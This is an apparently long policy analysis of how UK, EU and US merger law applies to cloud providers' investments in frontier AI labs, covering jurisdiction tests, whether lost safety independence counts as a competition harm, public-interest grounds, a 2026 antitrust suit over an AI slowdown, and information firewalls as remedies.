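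The partnership kept changing while the inquiry was open. Microsoft gained an observer seat on OpenAI's board in the month the inquiry began and gave it up seven months later. OpenAI then brought in other investors. Microsoft loosened its exclusive computing terms only six weeks before the decision. The CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing when it found that Microsoft lacked de facto control.

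The CMA does not say that its review caused any of these changes, though Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, a law firm's analysis of the case, suggests that the partnership may have changed in response to the investigation. The decision links the new computing terms to rapid growth in OpenAI's demand for computing, so OpenAI would probably have wanted the freedom to use other suppliers even without an inquiry.

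Microsoft gave no undertaking. The CMA could have accepted a binding one only if it had first found that it had jurisdiction and that the deal might harm competition. Microsoft and OpenAI therefore remained free to agree to a new board observer or exclusivity clause without asking the CMA. The CMA could open another investigation if the new terms gave Microsoft de facto control, but a non-voting observer would be very unlikely to give it that control.

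OpenAI has since become less tied to Microsoft, and Amazon now sells its models. OpenAI's contracts with other suppliers probably protect it better than the CMA's decision does, because OpenAI could not easily return to full exclusivity until those contracts ended.

### Anthropic's size today

Amazon avoided review in 2024 because Anthropic's UK revenue was too low, which is almost certainly no longer true. The current threshold is £100 million, or roughly $130 million. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, so it would pass the test if UK customers provided even half of one percent. The CMA used the last full financial year in the Amazon case, and Anthropic's accounts for 2025, when it was much smaller, might be closer to the threshold. Its 2026 accounts should be clearly above it.

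The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic, which its earlier decision left open. Since that decision, Amazon's total investment has grown more than fourfold, and Anthropic has committed to buying computing from Amazon until 2036. But Amazon still has no votes, and Anthropic's commitment to Google is now slightly larger than its commitment to Amazon, which makes Anthropic less dependent on either company alone. The CMA counted this kind of diversification in Google's favour in 2024.

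Amazon might also argue, as Microsoft did, that it gained any influence with its first investment, too long ago for the CMA to review. That argument would be awkward because Amazon consistently told the CMA in 2024 that it had not acquired material influence. The CMA can treat a series of transactions within two years as if they all happened on the date of the last one, so an investor that buys in stages does not necessarily escape review.

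### The EU and Germany

EU merger law applies when an investor becomes able to exercise "decisive influence" over a company on a lasting basis, whether through shares, contracts or other means. A minority investor usually has this influence only if it can veto the most important commercial decisions, such as the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers. Ordinary protections for minority shareholders are not enough. In 2019 Microsoft got a veto over OpenAI's structure and any merger or dissolution, which looks mostly like a protection of this kind.

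Under the Commission's guidance, economic dependence can amount to control. One example is a supplier that has very important long-term contracts with a company and also has structural links to it, such as shares. A cloud provider with a large stake and a ten-year chip contract resembles this example, but the Commission would still have to show that the provider could decide or block the lab's strategy.

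EU regulators did not think Microsoft had reached that level. Fortune (2024) reported in May that they saw no need to formally investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it did not meet the definition of a takeover. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the following month that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. This is compatible with the CMA's finding, since an investor can have a high level of material influence and still lack decisive influence.

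Size is a separate obstacle in the EU, because the Commission normally reviews only deals between companies with large turnovers. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets national authorities refer smaller deals to the Commission. For a time, starting in 2021, the Commission encouraged them to refer even deals that their own law did not cover. It used this approach to review the purchase of Grail, a cancer-test developer with no European revenue, by Illumina, a US maker of gene-sequencing machines.

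On September 3, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission cannot accept a referral from a national authority whose own law does not allow it to review the deal. Seven countries had asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and they withdrew their requests after the judgment. The Commission regarded the hiring and the licence together as a merger, but it could not examine whether the merger harmed competition. One day after the judgment, the CMA decided that it had jurisdiction over the same deal.

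The judgment did not rule out referrals from countries whose law lets them call in small deals for review. Italy used such a power later in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI chips, and the Commission cleared the purchase that December. An investment in a lab could reach the Commission by the same route. A referral would overcome the size threshold, but the Commission could still review the investment only if it gave the investor decisive influence over the lab.

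Germany has a lower threshold. Its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review a deal that gives one company a "competitively significant influence" over another, even if that influence is well short of control. A stake of 25% of the capital or of the votes is also enough, so non-voting shares can count. Amazon would be just under 25% even if it converted all its Anthropic notes into shares.

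German law also requires a sufficient connection to Germany, and two of Microsoft's AI deals did not meet this requirement. The Bundeskartellamt said in November 2023 that it could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, because OpenAI had not had substantial operations in Germany when Microsoft became involved. It added that it would have to reconsider if Microsoft increased its influence. A year later it found that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team was a kind of deal it could review, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany. As in the UK, a low standard of influence was not enough to bring deals with labs that were still small under review.

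### The US

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, prohibits buying "the whole or any part" of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. The buyer doesn't have to gain control, so the section can apply to a minority stake, with or without voting rights.

Section 7 has no deadline like the UK's either. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and sold it paint and fabrics. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that du Pont had violated Section 7 because its shares had helped it win General Motors' business. On the same basis, a US agency could challenge a stake that a cloud provider bought years ago if the stake now threatens competition.

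The Act exempts investors who buy stock "solely for investment" and do not use it, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition. A pension fund would normally qualify. Cloud providers would find it harder to qualify, because they have supply contracts and often consultation rights, and some of them sell competing models. If the exemption did not apply, an agency would still have to show that the deal was likely to harm competition.

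The notification rules are much narrower than the prohibition. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must report many large purchases to the FTC and the Justice Department before completing them. For shares, this duty generally covers only voting stock, so an investor can put billions of dollars into non-voting stock without filing. The agencies can still investigate, but they may have to discover the purchase themselves, usually after the investor has paid.

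The FTC studied the cloud-lab deals under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency examine an industry without accusing anyone of a violation. To undo an investment, it would have had to prove likely harm to competition while the labs were growing fast and other developers were raising billions. Its staff did not try to prove such harm in their report.

The FTC's report appeared on January 17, 2025, three days before a change of president. Andrew Ferguson, who had joined the partial dissent from it, became the agency's chair. The FTC could still bring a case over the same deals. It would have less trouble with jurisdiction than the CMA or the Commission, but it would have difficulty proving harm.

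### Criticism of the UK tests, and plans to change them

Foxglove, a British campaign group, complained that the CMA had spent more than a year on the Microsoft and OpenAI case, then closed it within weeks of getting a new interim chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's UK business. The published reasons do not suggest that the CMA was lenient towards Microsoft, since they describe its influence over OpenAI in strong terms. The complaint about delay is stronger, because an earlier decision would have had to assess the partnership while Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing.

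Businesses and their lawyers mostly complain that the CMA's reach is too wide. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called the grounds for suspecting influence over Mistral "threadbare at best". It argued that the CMA's test of dependence was vague enough to cast doubt on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer, which could discourage investors. Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* said that the CMA has applied its tests creatively, with sometimes inconsistent results. According to the firm, the share-of-supply test gave the CMA jurisdiction in over three-quarters of its initial merger investigations in the previous three years.

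In January 2026, the government proposed narrowing both tests. The CMA would have to choose from a fixed list of measures when it calculated a share of supply, and from a fixed list of factors when it assessed material influence. Weil's *UK government sets out CMA reform agenda* reports that the list of factors would also apply to de facto control. The CMA told the government it supported the vast majority of the reforms.

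One proposed factor is a minimum shareholding. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* gives the government's example of at least 15%. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are both slightly below that, and non-voting shares might not count at all. Under that threshold, the CMA would have to rely on other factors in the list. The wording on supply contracts and financial dependence would matter most for cloud-lab deals, because the CMA could not consider any source of influence missing from a closed list.

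The reform has moved slowly. The UK Government's *King's Speech 2026*, which set out its legislative plans on May 13, included a Competition Reform Bill. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* noted that ministers had announced the bill before publishing their formal response to the consultation. At the end of October, the consultation page for the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* still described the feedback as under analysis and attributed the proposals to the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government".

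The five UK decisions came before the largest investments. The CMA's four months to review the first part of Google's April 2026 commitment to Anthropic would have ended in August. The CMA might still be able to act on later payments, particularly because Google can tie them to revenue targets. That arrangement is closer to the financial dependence described in the CMA's guidance than anything the CMA found in 2024. Amazon had finished funding its investment in OpenAI by August, so the period for reviewing that deal probably ends in December 2026. Under the reasoning in the Google decision, the CMA would struggle to find that Amazon has material influence, because its stake is small and OpenAI has Microsoft as an alternative supplier.

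## Whether losing safety independence counts as a harm in merger law

An authority with jurisdiction over a cloud-lab deal still has to show that the deal harms competition. The UK test is whether the deal causes a "substantial lessening of competition", and the EU and US tests are similar. To protect a lab's safety independence, the authority would have to show that losing it harms competition, or rely on one of the few laws that let governments consider other public interests.

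### The competition argument

Merger law covers more than prices. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* count the range and quality of products as part of consumers' welfare. The EU guidelines in force during 2026 date from 2004 and 2008, and the European Commission (2021) includes them in a collection of its merger rules. Under them, a merger can do harm by reducing quality or innovation as well as by raising prices. If safety is part of an AI model's quality, a deal that made a lab less careful could therefore harm competition. The argument needs four premises:

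1. Customers value the safety of the models they buy.
2. Labs compete with each other on safety.
3. The investor could weaken the lab's safety decisions, and would gain by doing so.
4. Rival labs would not make up for the loss.

The Commission reasoned this way about privacy when Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016. It said that privacy concerns as such fell outside competition law, but that it could consider them if consumers saw privacy as a significant part of quality and the companies competed on it. It found that professional social networks did compete on privacy, and worried that the merger would squeeze out a rival that protected its users better than LinkedIn did.

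Safety would have to meet the same conditions. Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU* reports that the Commission's 2026 draft merger guidelines added privacy, sustainability and resilience to the examples of what companies compete on besides price. Mondaq does not list safety among these examples, so an authority would probably have to treat it as a kind of quality. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the final version in December, for mergers notified after January 1, 2027. The final version includes more detailed guidance on harm to innovation, which might help an authority argue that an investor had distorted a lab's research.

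### Whether customers value safety and labs compete on it

Customers value safety that protects them much more than safety that protects other people, just as car buyers pay more readily for good brakes than for clean exhaust. A bank would pay more for an AI model that doesn't leak account details or delete files it was supposed to keep. The same bank gets almost nothing from a model's refusal to help a stranger attack a power grid. It might even prefer a less cautious model if the cautious one also refuses harmless requests.

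The safety decisions that matter most at a frontier lab are mostly of the second kind, because they protect people who are not the lab's customers. Customers do have some stake in them. A bank could be a victim of the cyberattacks that a dangerous model makes easier, and a large company may not want to be seen buying from a reckless supplier. But one bank's choice of model barely changes its own risk of attack, so the bank has little reason to pay more for a safer model.

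Labs advertise their safety work by publishing test results alongside new models, and Anthropic has built much of its reputation on being careful, but this is weak evidence that labs compete on safety. A lab might publish the same results to please regulators or attract researchers. An authority would want evidence, perhaps from sales records or internal documents, that customers had changed labs over safety, or that managers had spent more on testing because they feared losing customers to a more careful rival. The public versions of the reviews of cloud-lab deals contain little evidence of this kind, because the authorities were mostly looking for influence over commercial policy.

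### Whether the investor would weaken safety, and whether rivals would replace it

A strategic investor's leverage over a lab comes mainly from computing contracts, funding and licences. US merger guidelines recognise that a minority stake can add to it. The 2023 version, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson kept in force, lists three concerns about partial ownership: the investor may influence the company's conduct, compete less hard against it, or learn its commercial secrets.

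It is harder to show that the investor would want to weaken safety, partly because of what rivals would do. If customers can see that a lab has become careless, and mind enough to leave, they will move to more careful rivals. The lab will lose sales and the investor will lose money, which gives the investor a reason not to interfere. The switch also limits the harm if it does interfere. If customers can't see the difference, rivals won't win them over, but then it is also doubtful that labs were competing on safety in the first place.

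The argument works best when customers care about safety but are slow to notice a decline or find it expensive to change labs. Cross-ownership would also strengthen an authority's case. A customer who left Anthropic for OpenAI over safety would still be buying from a lab that Amazon partly owns, possibly through Amazon's cloud. Amazon would therefore lose less from the switch than an investor that had backed only Anthropic.

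The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If an authority thought each was 80% likely and treated them as independent, it would give the argument about a 41% chance of holding. That is below the standard the CMA must apply after an in-depth investigation, which is that harm is more likely than not. In practice the premises depend on each other, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

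An investor's pressure for an early release is also hard to treat as a harm, because customers get a new product sooner and merger authorities usually regard that as a benefit. Pressure for a delay fits existing law more easily, particularly if the investor sells a competing model. If Google used its position as an investor in Anthropic to postpone the next Claude so that Gemini could catch up, an authority would recognise a standard harm to competition without mentioning safety.

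An authority could therefore protect safety decisions indirectly. It could object to a rival's influence over the lab's launch dates and accept a remedy that bars the rival from interfering with those dates at all. That remedy would protect the lab from pressure to launch sooner as well as pressure to delay. It would be much harder to justify if the investor had no competing model.

Courts have rarely tested this. In one related case, ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026 but would not let Microsoft force the dispute into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The case was not a merger challenge and concerned computing rather than safety, so it is weak evidence of how an authority would fare.

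### An example of the investor's incentive

Suppose a lab has finished a model and is deciding whether to spend three more months on safeguards. Waiting would cost it $300 million in lost profit. It would also remove a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the lab $20 billion, saving it $400 million on average. Waiting would therefore leave the lab $100 million better off on average.

An investor with a 20% stake gets $20 million of that gain. Avoiding the damage an accident would do to its reputation is worth another $50 million to the investor. But it would lose $250 million in margin on its cloud and on products that use the new model, so an immediate release leaves it $180 million better off. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with two of them.

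| Effect of waiting ($ million) | Investor with 20% | Same company with no stake | Investor with 20% and more reputation at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the lab's gain | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Avoided damage to its own name | +50 | +50 | +300 |
| Lost cloud and product margin | −250 | −250 | −250 |
| Total | −180 | −200 | +70 |

If the investor sold its stake, release would be worth $200 million more to it than waiting, up from $180 million. The sale would remove any influence that came with the shares, such as a right to be consulted, but it would widen the conflict between the two companies, because the lab would be buying computing power from a supplier that no longer shared its losses. If more of the investor's own reputation were at risk, it would agree with the lab and favour waiting by $70 million.

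The size of the conflict also depends on how likely the accident is. The lab prefers to wait if the chance is above 1.5%. The investor with a 20% stake and $50 million of avoided damage would agree to wait only above about 4.8%, assuming the $50 million rises and falls with the risk. Without the stake, it would agree only above 10%. Nobody can measure the chance of such an accident to within a few percentage points, so an investor could defend almost any preference, perhaps sincerely, by disputing the lab's estimate.

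A merger authority has to show that the deal causes the harm, and here the investor could fairly argue that its stake makes it more careful. The authority would have to answer that the investment and the supply contract were one deal, or that the shares gave the investor influence an ordinary supplier would lack.

The authority would also have to compare the deal with what would have happened otherwise. Without the investor's money, the lab might have been smaller and had less to spend on safety research. But it might instead have raised the money from pension funds with no cloud business to protect, which would make the deal look worse.

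### Harm to the public at large

The example counts only gains and losses to the lab and the investor. If the accident also cost the public $30 billion that neither company had to pay, waiting would be worth another $600 million to society on average, but the figures in the table would not change.

The strongest objection to using merger law is that the harm from a badly tested model can be an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the sale. Externalities are usually a matter for regulation or liability law. If criminals use such a model to shut down a hospital, the patients are harmed whether or not they have ever bought an AI product, and they would be harmed just as much if the lab had fifty competitors. An authority that called this a loss of competition would be using a competition statute to regulate AI, and a court would probably stop it.

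In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. Although most of the benefit of cleaner exhaust goes to people other than the car's buyer, the Commission treated exhaust cleaning as something on which car makers should compete. By analogy, labs could compete on how well their models protect people who don't use them.

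The analogy is limited. The purpose of the car makers' agreement was to restrict competition, so the Commission did not have to prove its effect on buyers. A merger authority has to predict effects, so it would need evidence that labs had competed on protecting the public and that an investor's influence was likely to reduce that competition.

The EU's draft guidelines also suggest that harm to people who aren't customers may not count. Hogan Lovells explains that merging companies may claim "collective benefits", such as less pollution, only where the consumers who benefit substantially overlap with those the merger harms. This rule concerns defences to a merger, but it would be odd for the Commission to ignore benefits to non-customers and then count harms to them. AI companies have so many users that the overlap between customers and the public might be large. Even so, an authority would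 have a stronger case if it relied on harm to people as customers.

Whether competition makes labs safer is also disputed. The competition argument is based on the assumption that labs try to outdo each other on safety and that an investor would interfere with this. But labs may also cut testing to launch before their rivals, as Amodei has warned. Where that happens, more competition could mean less safety, and an authority that protected competition would not necessarily protect the public.

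### What officials said in September 2026

This dispute became public on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

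Three days later, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought such companies wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He gave this as his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set AI policy. By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators. The administration took a line similar to Ferguson's, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

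The EU's competition chief took a different approach that month, arguing that competition among AI companies reduces risk while raising concerns about the need to regulate them. At about the same time, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about joint safety work before deciding whether it was a problem. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports both remarks.

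The EU view helps the competition argument because it gives an authority a reason to treat an investor's power over a lab as a safety problem too. Ferguson's remarks are less discouraging than they seem, because he was objecting to a request by large AI companies for freedom from antitrust law, whereas a merger remedy would restrict some of the largest technology companies. But an FTC under his leadership would probably be sceptical if a lab asked it for protection on safety grounds.

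Critics outside government were also suspicious of the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already accommodate genuine safety cooperation, which would make an exemption unnecessary.

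### The lawsuit over slowing development

On September 18, four consumers who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they claim that the four companies agreed to slow down AI development, violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

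*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based on public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei proposed the slowdown in his essay, and the heads of the other companies responded favourably the same day. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had begun working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk.

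A public exchange like this may not amount to an agreement. Executives can all favour a slowdown in principle without promising each other anything, and Altman's statement could refer to joint work on safety standards that doesn't delay any model. So far these are only the plaintiffs' claims, which have no legal authority.

The suit still shows how antitrust lawyers can treat a safety claim. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers' professional society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because antitrust policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". A sincere belief that less competition would be safer is therefore not enough to justify an agreement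 between competitors, although companies can often defend joint standards that improve their products.

The plaintiffs also define quality in a way that conflicts with the competition argument for safety independence. They say that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable, so customers benefit from getting better models sooner. An investor pressing a lab to release early could make the same argument. An authority would then have to explain why customers were better off getting a safer model three months later, and the investor's lawyers could quote the plaintiffs against it.

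Section 1 applies only to agreements, however. A lab that decides by itself to delay a model has made no agreement with a competitor, so a remedy that kept investors out of such decisions would not need an antitrust exemption. The remedy might also reduce the legal risk where one company has invested in two labs, because an investor that discussed each lab's release plans with the other could help them coordinate.

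### Public-interest grounds in the UK

Some laws let a government act on a merger for reasons other than competition. Section 58 of the UK's Enterprise Act 2002 lists the media, the stability of the financial system, and the country's ability to deal with public health emergencies. Ministers have used the media grounds in several cases, some about editorial independence. The list used to include national security, which has had its own statute since 2022, but it has never included AI safety.

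The Secretary of State starts the process by issuing a public interest intervention notice. The CMA then reports on jurisdiction and competition, and the Secretary of State decides whether the merger is against the public interest. The Secretary of State can impose conditions on this basis even if the merger does not harm competition, so an authority would not have to show that customers pay for safety or that rivals would fail to replace it.

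The minister can also add a new ground by an order that both Houses of Parliament approve, and can intervene in a deal before the order has passed. The government has added grounds quickly in emergencies. It added financial stability in October 2008, during the banking crisis, so that Lloyds TSB could buy HBOS, a failing rival. It added public health emergencies in June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The minister could use the same power to add a ground such as "the independence of safety decisions about highly capable AI models".

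Adding it would not solve the problem of jurisdiction. Except in a few special cases, a deal has to count as a merger under the Act before a minister can use section 58, and the four-month limit still applies. A new ground in 2025 would not have let the government reopen Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, because the CMA had found no new merger to review. Amazon and Google could also keep arguing that their non-voting stakes in Anthropic give them no material influence.

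It would also let a politician make the decision. In 2008 the competition authority warned that the HBOS deal could harm competition, and the minister used the new ground to approve it. A minister who wanted AI investment in the UK could similarly approve a deal by finding that a cloud provider's money made a lab more stable and therefore safer. A new ground would have to be worded fairly narrowly to prevent this.

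### Public-interest grounds in the EU and the US

Article 21(4) of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states, but not the Commission, take measures against a merger to protect "legitimate interests" other than competition. The listed interests are public security, media plurality and the rules that keep financial companies sound. A government that wants to rely on another interest must first tell the Commission, which has 25 working days to decide whether to recognise it.

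Public security looks like the most promising of these for a dangerous AI model, especially one that could help people attack computer systems. EU courts interpret it narrowly, requiring a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A government would probably need to show why a particular investor's influence over a particular lab created such a threat in its own country. According to Mondaq's *A new playbook for EU merger control*, the draft guidelines also mention consumer protection as an interest the Commission might recognise. A government using it would again have to link the risk to consumers.

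The Commission enforces these limits. In 2022 it found that Hungary had broken Article 21 by blocking an Austrian insurer's purchase of Aegon's Hungarian business without showing that the purchase threatened a legitimate interest. The guidelines adopted in December 2026 give governments more detail on when they may intervene.

Article 21(4) only allows a government to use powers it already has under national law; it does not create a power to impose conditions. It matters only for mergers that fall under the Commission's jurisdiction, which do not include purchases of minority stakes that give no decisive influence. A member state could act on such a stake without using Article 21(4) if it had a suitable national law and respected the EU's rules on free movement of capital.

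The US has no general public-interest test for mergers. Section 7 of the Clayton Act allows a merger to be blocked only for its effect on competition, and in 1963 the Supreme Court refused to save an anticompetitive bank merger on "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". The same principle makes it difficult to challenge a merger that endangers the public without harming competition. Congress has created some exceptions. The Federal Communications Commission can consider the public interest when a broadcasting licence changes hands, and a separate committee reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. Neither exception would normally cover an investment by Amazon, Google or Microsoft in an American lab. A US agency would have to argue that the lab's loss of safety independence harms competition, or wait for Congress to pass a new law.

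## Limiting what the investor sees and where it votes

An authority that has established jurisdiction and harm must then choose a remedy. The mildest remedies let the investor keep its shares and contracts but limit what it learns about the lab and which of the lab's decisions it can take part in. A harsher remedy requires the investor to sell some or all of its shares.

### How a firewall is built

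A firewall is a rule, backed by procedures, that keeps specified information from specified people. US agencies have used firewalls when a company buys a supplier that its rivals depend on. The rivals have to share some of their plans with the supplier, and without a firewall the new owner could read them.

In 2010, Google agreed to buy one such supplier, ITA Software, for $700 million. Many travel websites, including the five largest US sites that compared fares without selling tickets, used ITA's program QPX to find airfares. Google was planning its own flight search. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2011) gives two main concerns: Google might deny its rivals access to QPX or let it deteriorate, and it might use their confidential data to compete with them. The firewall addressed the concern about confidential data.

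The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2011) barred, with a few exceptions, anyone who developed Google's flight search or made day-to-day strategic decisions about it from seeing each site's settings for QPX and its confidential product and marketing plans. Google could use the sites' confidential information only for listed purposes, such as serving the site that had supplied it, billing, and improving QPX, and had to keep it from employees who did not need it for one of those purposes.

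Google had 30 days to submit its procedures to the Justice Department for approval. The department could inspect records, interview staff, and ask for a list of employees who had seen protected information and also had other jobs at the company. The order expired after five years.

The judgment let Google move employees freely between jobs, including those who had seen rivals' secrets. These employees still had to obey the limits on using the secrets, but relying on something they remembered did not count as use unless they had memorised it on purpose or meant to evade the judgment. This exception was probably tolerable for software settings, which are hard to remember. It would make a firewall around a lab ineffective, because the most valuable secret may be easy to remember, such as a launch moving from January to March.

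The FTC imposed a stricter firewall when Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK for $7.8 billion in 2018. Northrop builds missiles, and Orbital was one of only two viable US suppliers of the solid rocket motors that propel them. After the purchase, other missile makers would have to give their designs to a company owned by their competitor. The FTC's *Northrop Grumman Corporation and Orbital ATK, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2018) explains that Northrop had to set up a separate team for each outside customer and keep all of them apart from its own missile team. Northrop's missile business was also barred from passing what it learned from rival motor makers to Northrop's own motor business.

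The Defense Department appoints a compliance officer, who can interview staff, inspect sites, demand documents and hire advisers at Northrop's expense. According to the Department of Defense's *Notice to Publicize Consent Order, Notify Public of DoD Compliance Officer* (2024), the order runs until June 2038. The department buys the missiles, so it understands the technology and loses money if competition fails. An authority would struggle to find an equally well-placed monitor for a frontier lab, which has millions of customers and usually knows more about its models than any customer does.

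Despite this order, Boeing withdrew in July 2019 from the competition to build the next US intercontinental missile, complaining that owning Orbital gave Northrop an unfair advantage. Northrop, the only remaining bidder, won the contract. The FTC began investigating Northrop's compliance with the order in October 2019. Almost three years later, the company's chief executive was still rejecting concerns about compliance, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Northrop CEO says company complying with FTC order mandating competition* (2022). The investigation shows how long an authority can take to find out whether a company is complying. It does not show that information leaked, and Boeing's complaint was largely about cost, which a firewall cannot change.

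The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. Breaking an FTC order costs a little over $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A year-long violation would cost nearly $20 million, which any large cloud provider could easily afford.

### What a firewall would cover in a lab

Google and Northrop each had to keep other companies' secrets from their own business units that competed with those companies. When a cloud provider invests in an AI lab, the investor is also the lab's supplier, and the lab gives it secrets directly. Some of the provider's employees need this information to do their jobs, so the firewall has to separate them from the rest of the company.

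| Information | Who at the provider needs it | Who should not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates and delays | Staff preparing the launch on the provider's cloud, shortly beforehand | Senior executives, investment staff, the team building a rival model |
| Safety test results for unreleased models | Named safety and security staff, if they have to act | Everyone else |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | A few engineers who keep the model running | The rival model team, and anyone without an operational task |
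| Usage and revenue data held by the cloud | Staff in billing, capacity planning and abuse detection | Investment staff, the rival model team |
| Forecasts of computing needs | Chip and data-centre planners | Investment staff, the rival model team |

Investors have already been receiving much of this information. FTC staff found that at least one provider could see its lab's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another provider's documents described the partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what AI developers would need from data centres in future. At least one provider regarded its partnership as a stopgap until its own model was competitive.

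The lab's forecasts of its computing needs are the hardest information to keep confidential, because a provider that builds data centres for the lab must know those needs years ahead. A postponed training run may also leave chips idle. The firewall can limit who learns of the delay, but it cannot prevent the provider's planners from noticing the unused capacity.

Separate teams are also less independent of each other than they look. One provider said publicly that its investment in a lab and the lab's commitment to spend money on the provider's cloud were separate deals, negotiated by different teams. FTC staff reported that documents from several companies suggested the companies saw the two deals as linked, and one provider listed the cloud contract first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. An executive who sets the goals for both teams can use what one team knows to direct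 the other.

The firewall therefore matters most for the investor's senior executives. The Google order defined its barred employees by their day-to-day work on flight search, which may not have covered a chief executive who looked at the product only once a month. A lab is more likely to hear from such a person. Satya Nadella, for example, texted Sam Altman himself to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. A useful firewall would name the investor's chief executive, finance chief and head of cloud business as barred recipients.

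The rule would also have to bind the lab. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Nadella by asking whether he had a preference. A rule that applied only to Microsoft's staff would not have stopped Altman from volunteering a launch date. Access logs would not help much here, because they can show who opened a test report or copied a file of weights, but not what people say in conversation.

### What still has to get through

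Some information has to reach the provider quickly for safety reasons. If attackers break into a data centre where a lab's weights are stored, the lab and the provider's security staff have to share what they know within hours. The provider may also need to know what the stolen model can do to judge how urgently to warn its customers.

A firewall could also delay warnings about dangerous capabilities. Suppose a lab discovers that a model already on sale can help people break into power stations. The provider also sells the model through its cloud, so it has to restrict access there too. If the firewall delayed the lab's warning while lawyers checked whether it was allowed, the public would be less safe.

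The order could name a few safety and security employees at the provider who may receive such warnings at any time. They could use the information only to protect systems and customers, and would record each disclosure. They could tell executives what action to take without sharing the lab's test results or its plans for the next model.

This works less well for a model that the lab has not released. A provider that is warned the model is dangerous also learns that the launch will probably be late. The provider can usually wait for the warning unless it already has a licensed copy of the model, in which case it has to know immediately because its engineers might otherwise test the model on customers. Limiting the provider's early access to the model would therefore make the firewall easier to run.

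A firewall could also end useful cooperation, because an investor with good safety staff may catch a problem that the lab has missed. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board reviewed several models before release, and Microsoft could not have taken part without seeing test results. An authority could allow joint reviews that the lab has asked for, as long as the reviewers do not report to the people who run the investment or sell the model.

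When it works, a firewall stops the investor from learning about a delay early enough to argue against it, and from using the lab's secrets to build a competing product. It does not stop the investor from punishing the lab for the delay. The investor will notice when the lab misses the expected launch date, and can still hold back chips or bargain harder over the next contract.

### The CMA's doubts about Nvidia and Arm

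In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, which designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers, for about $40 billion. Many of Arm's customers competed with Nvidia and worried that it would restrict their access to Arm's designs. They had also given Arm confidential information about their own products.

Nvidia offered the CMA five-year promises. It would keep licensing Arm's designs on open terms, give rivals early access to new technology, and honour Arm's confidentiality agreements. Customers could sign new agreements that allowed only specified staff to use their information, and only for specified purposes. A monitoring trustee would oversee these promises.

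The CMA (2021) rejected the offer. It feared that Arm's staff would work with Nvidia's or transfer to other divisions, taking with them what they had learned from competitors' products. The trustee would have to rely on customers to report suspected breaches, but customers could not see inside the merged company, so they might never discover a breach or might be unable to get evidence of one. The CMA also thought five years was far too short for an industry with long development cycles.

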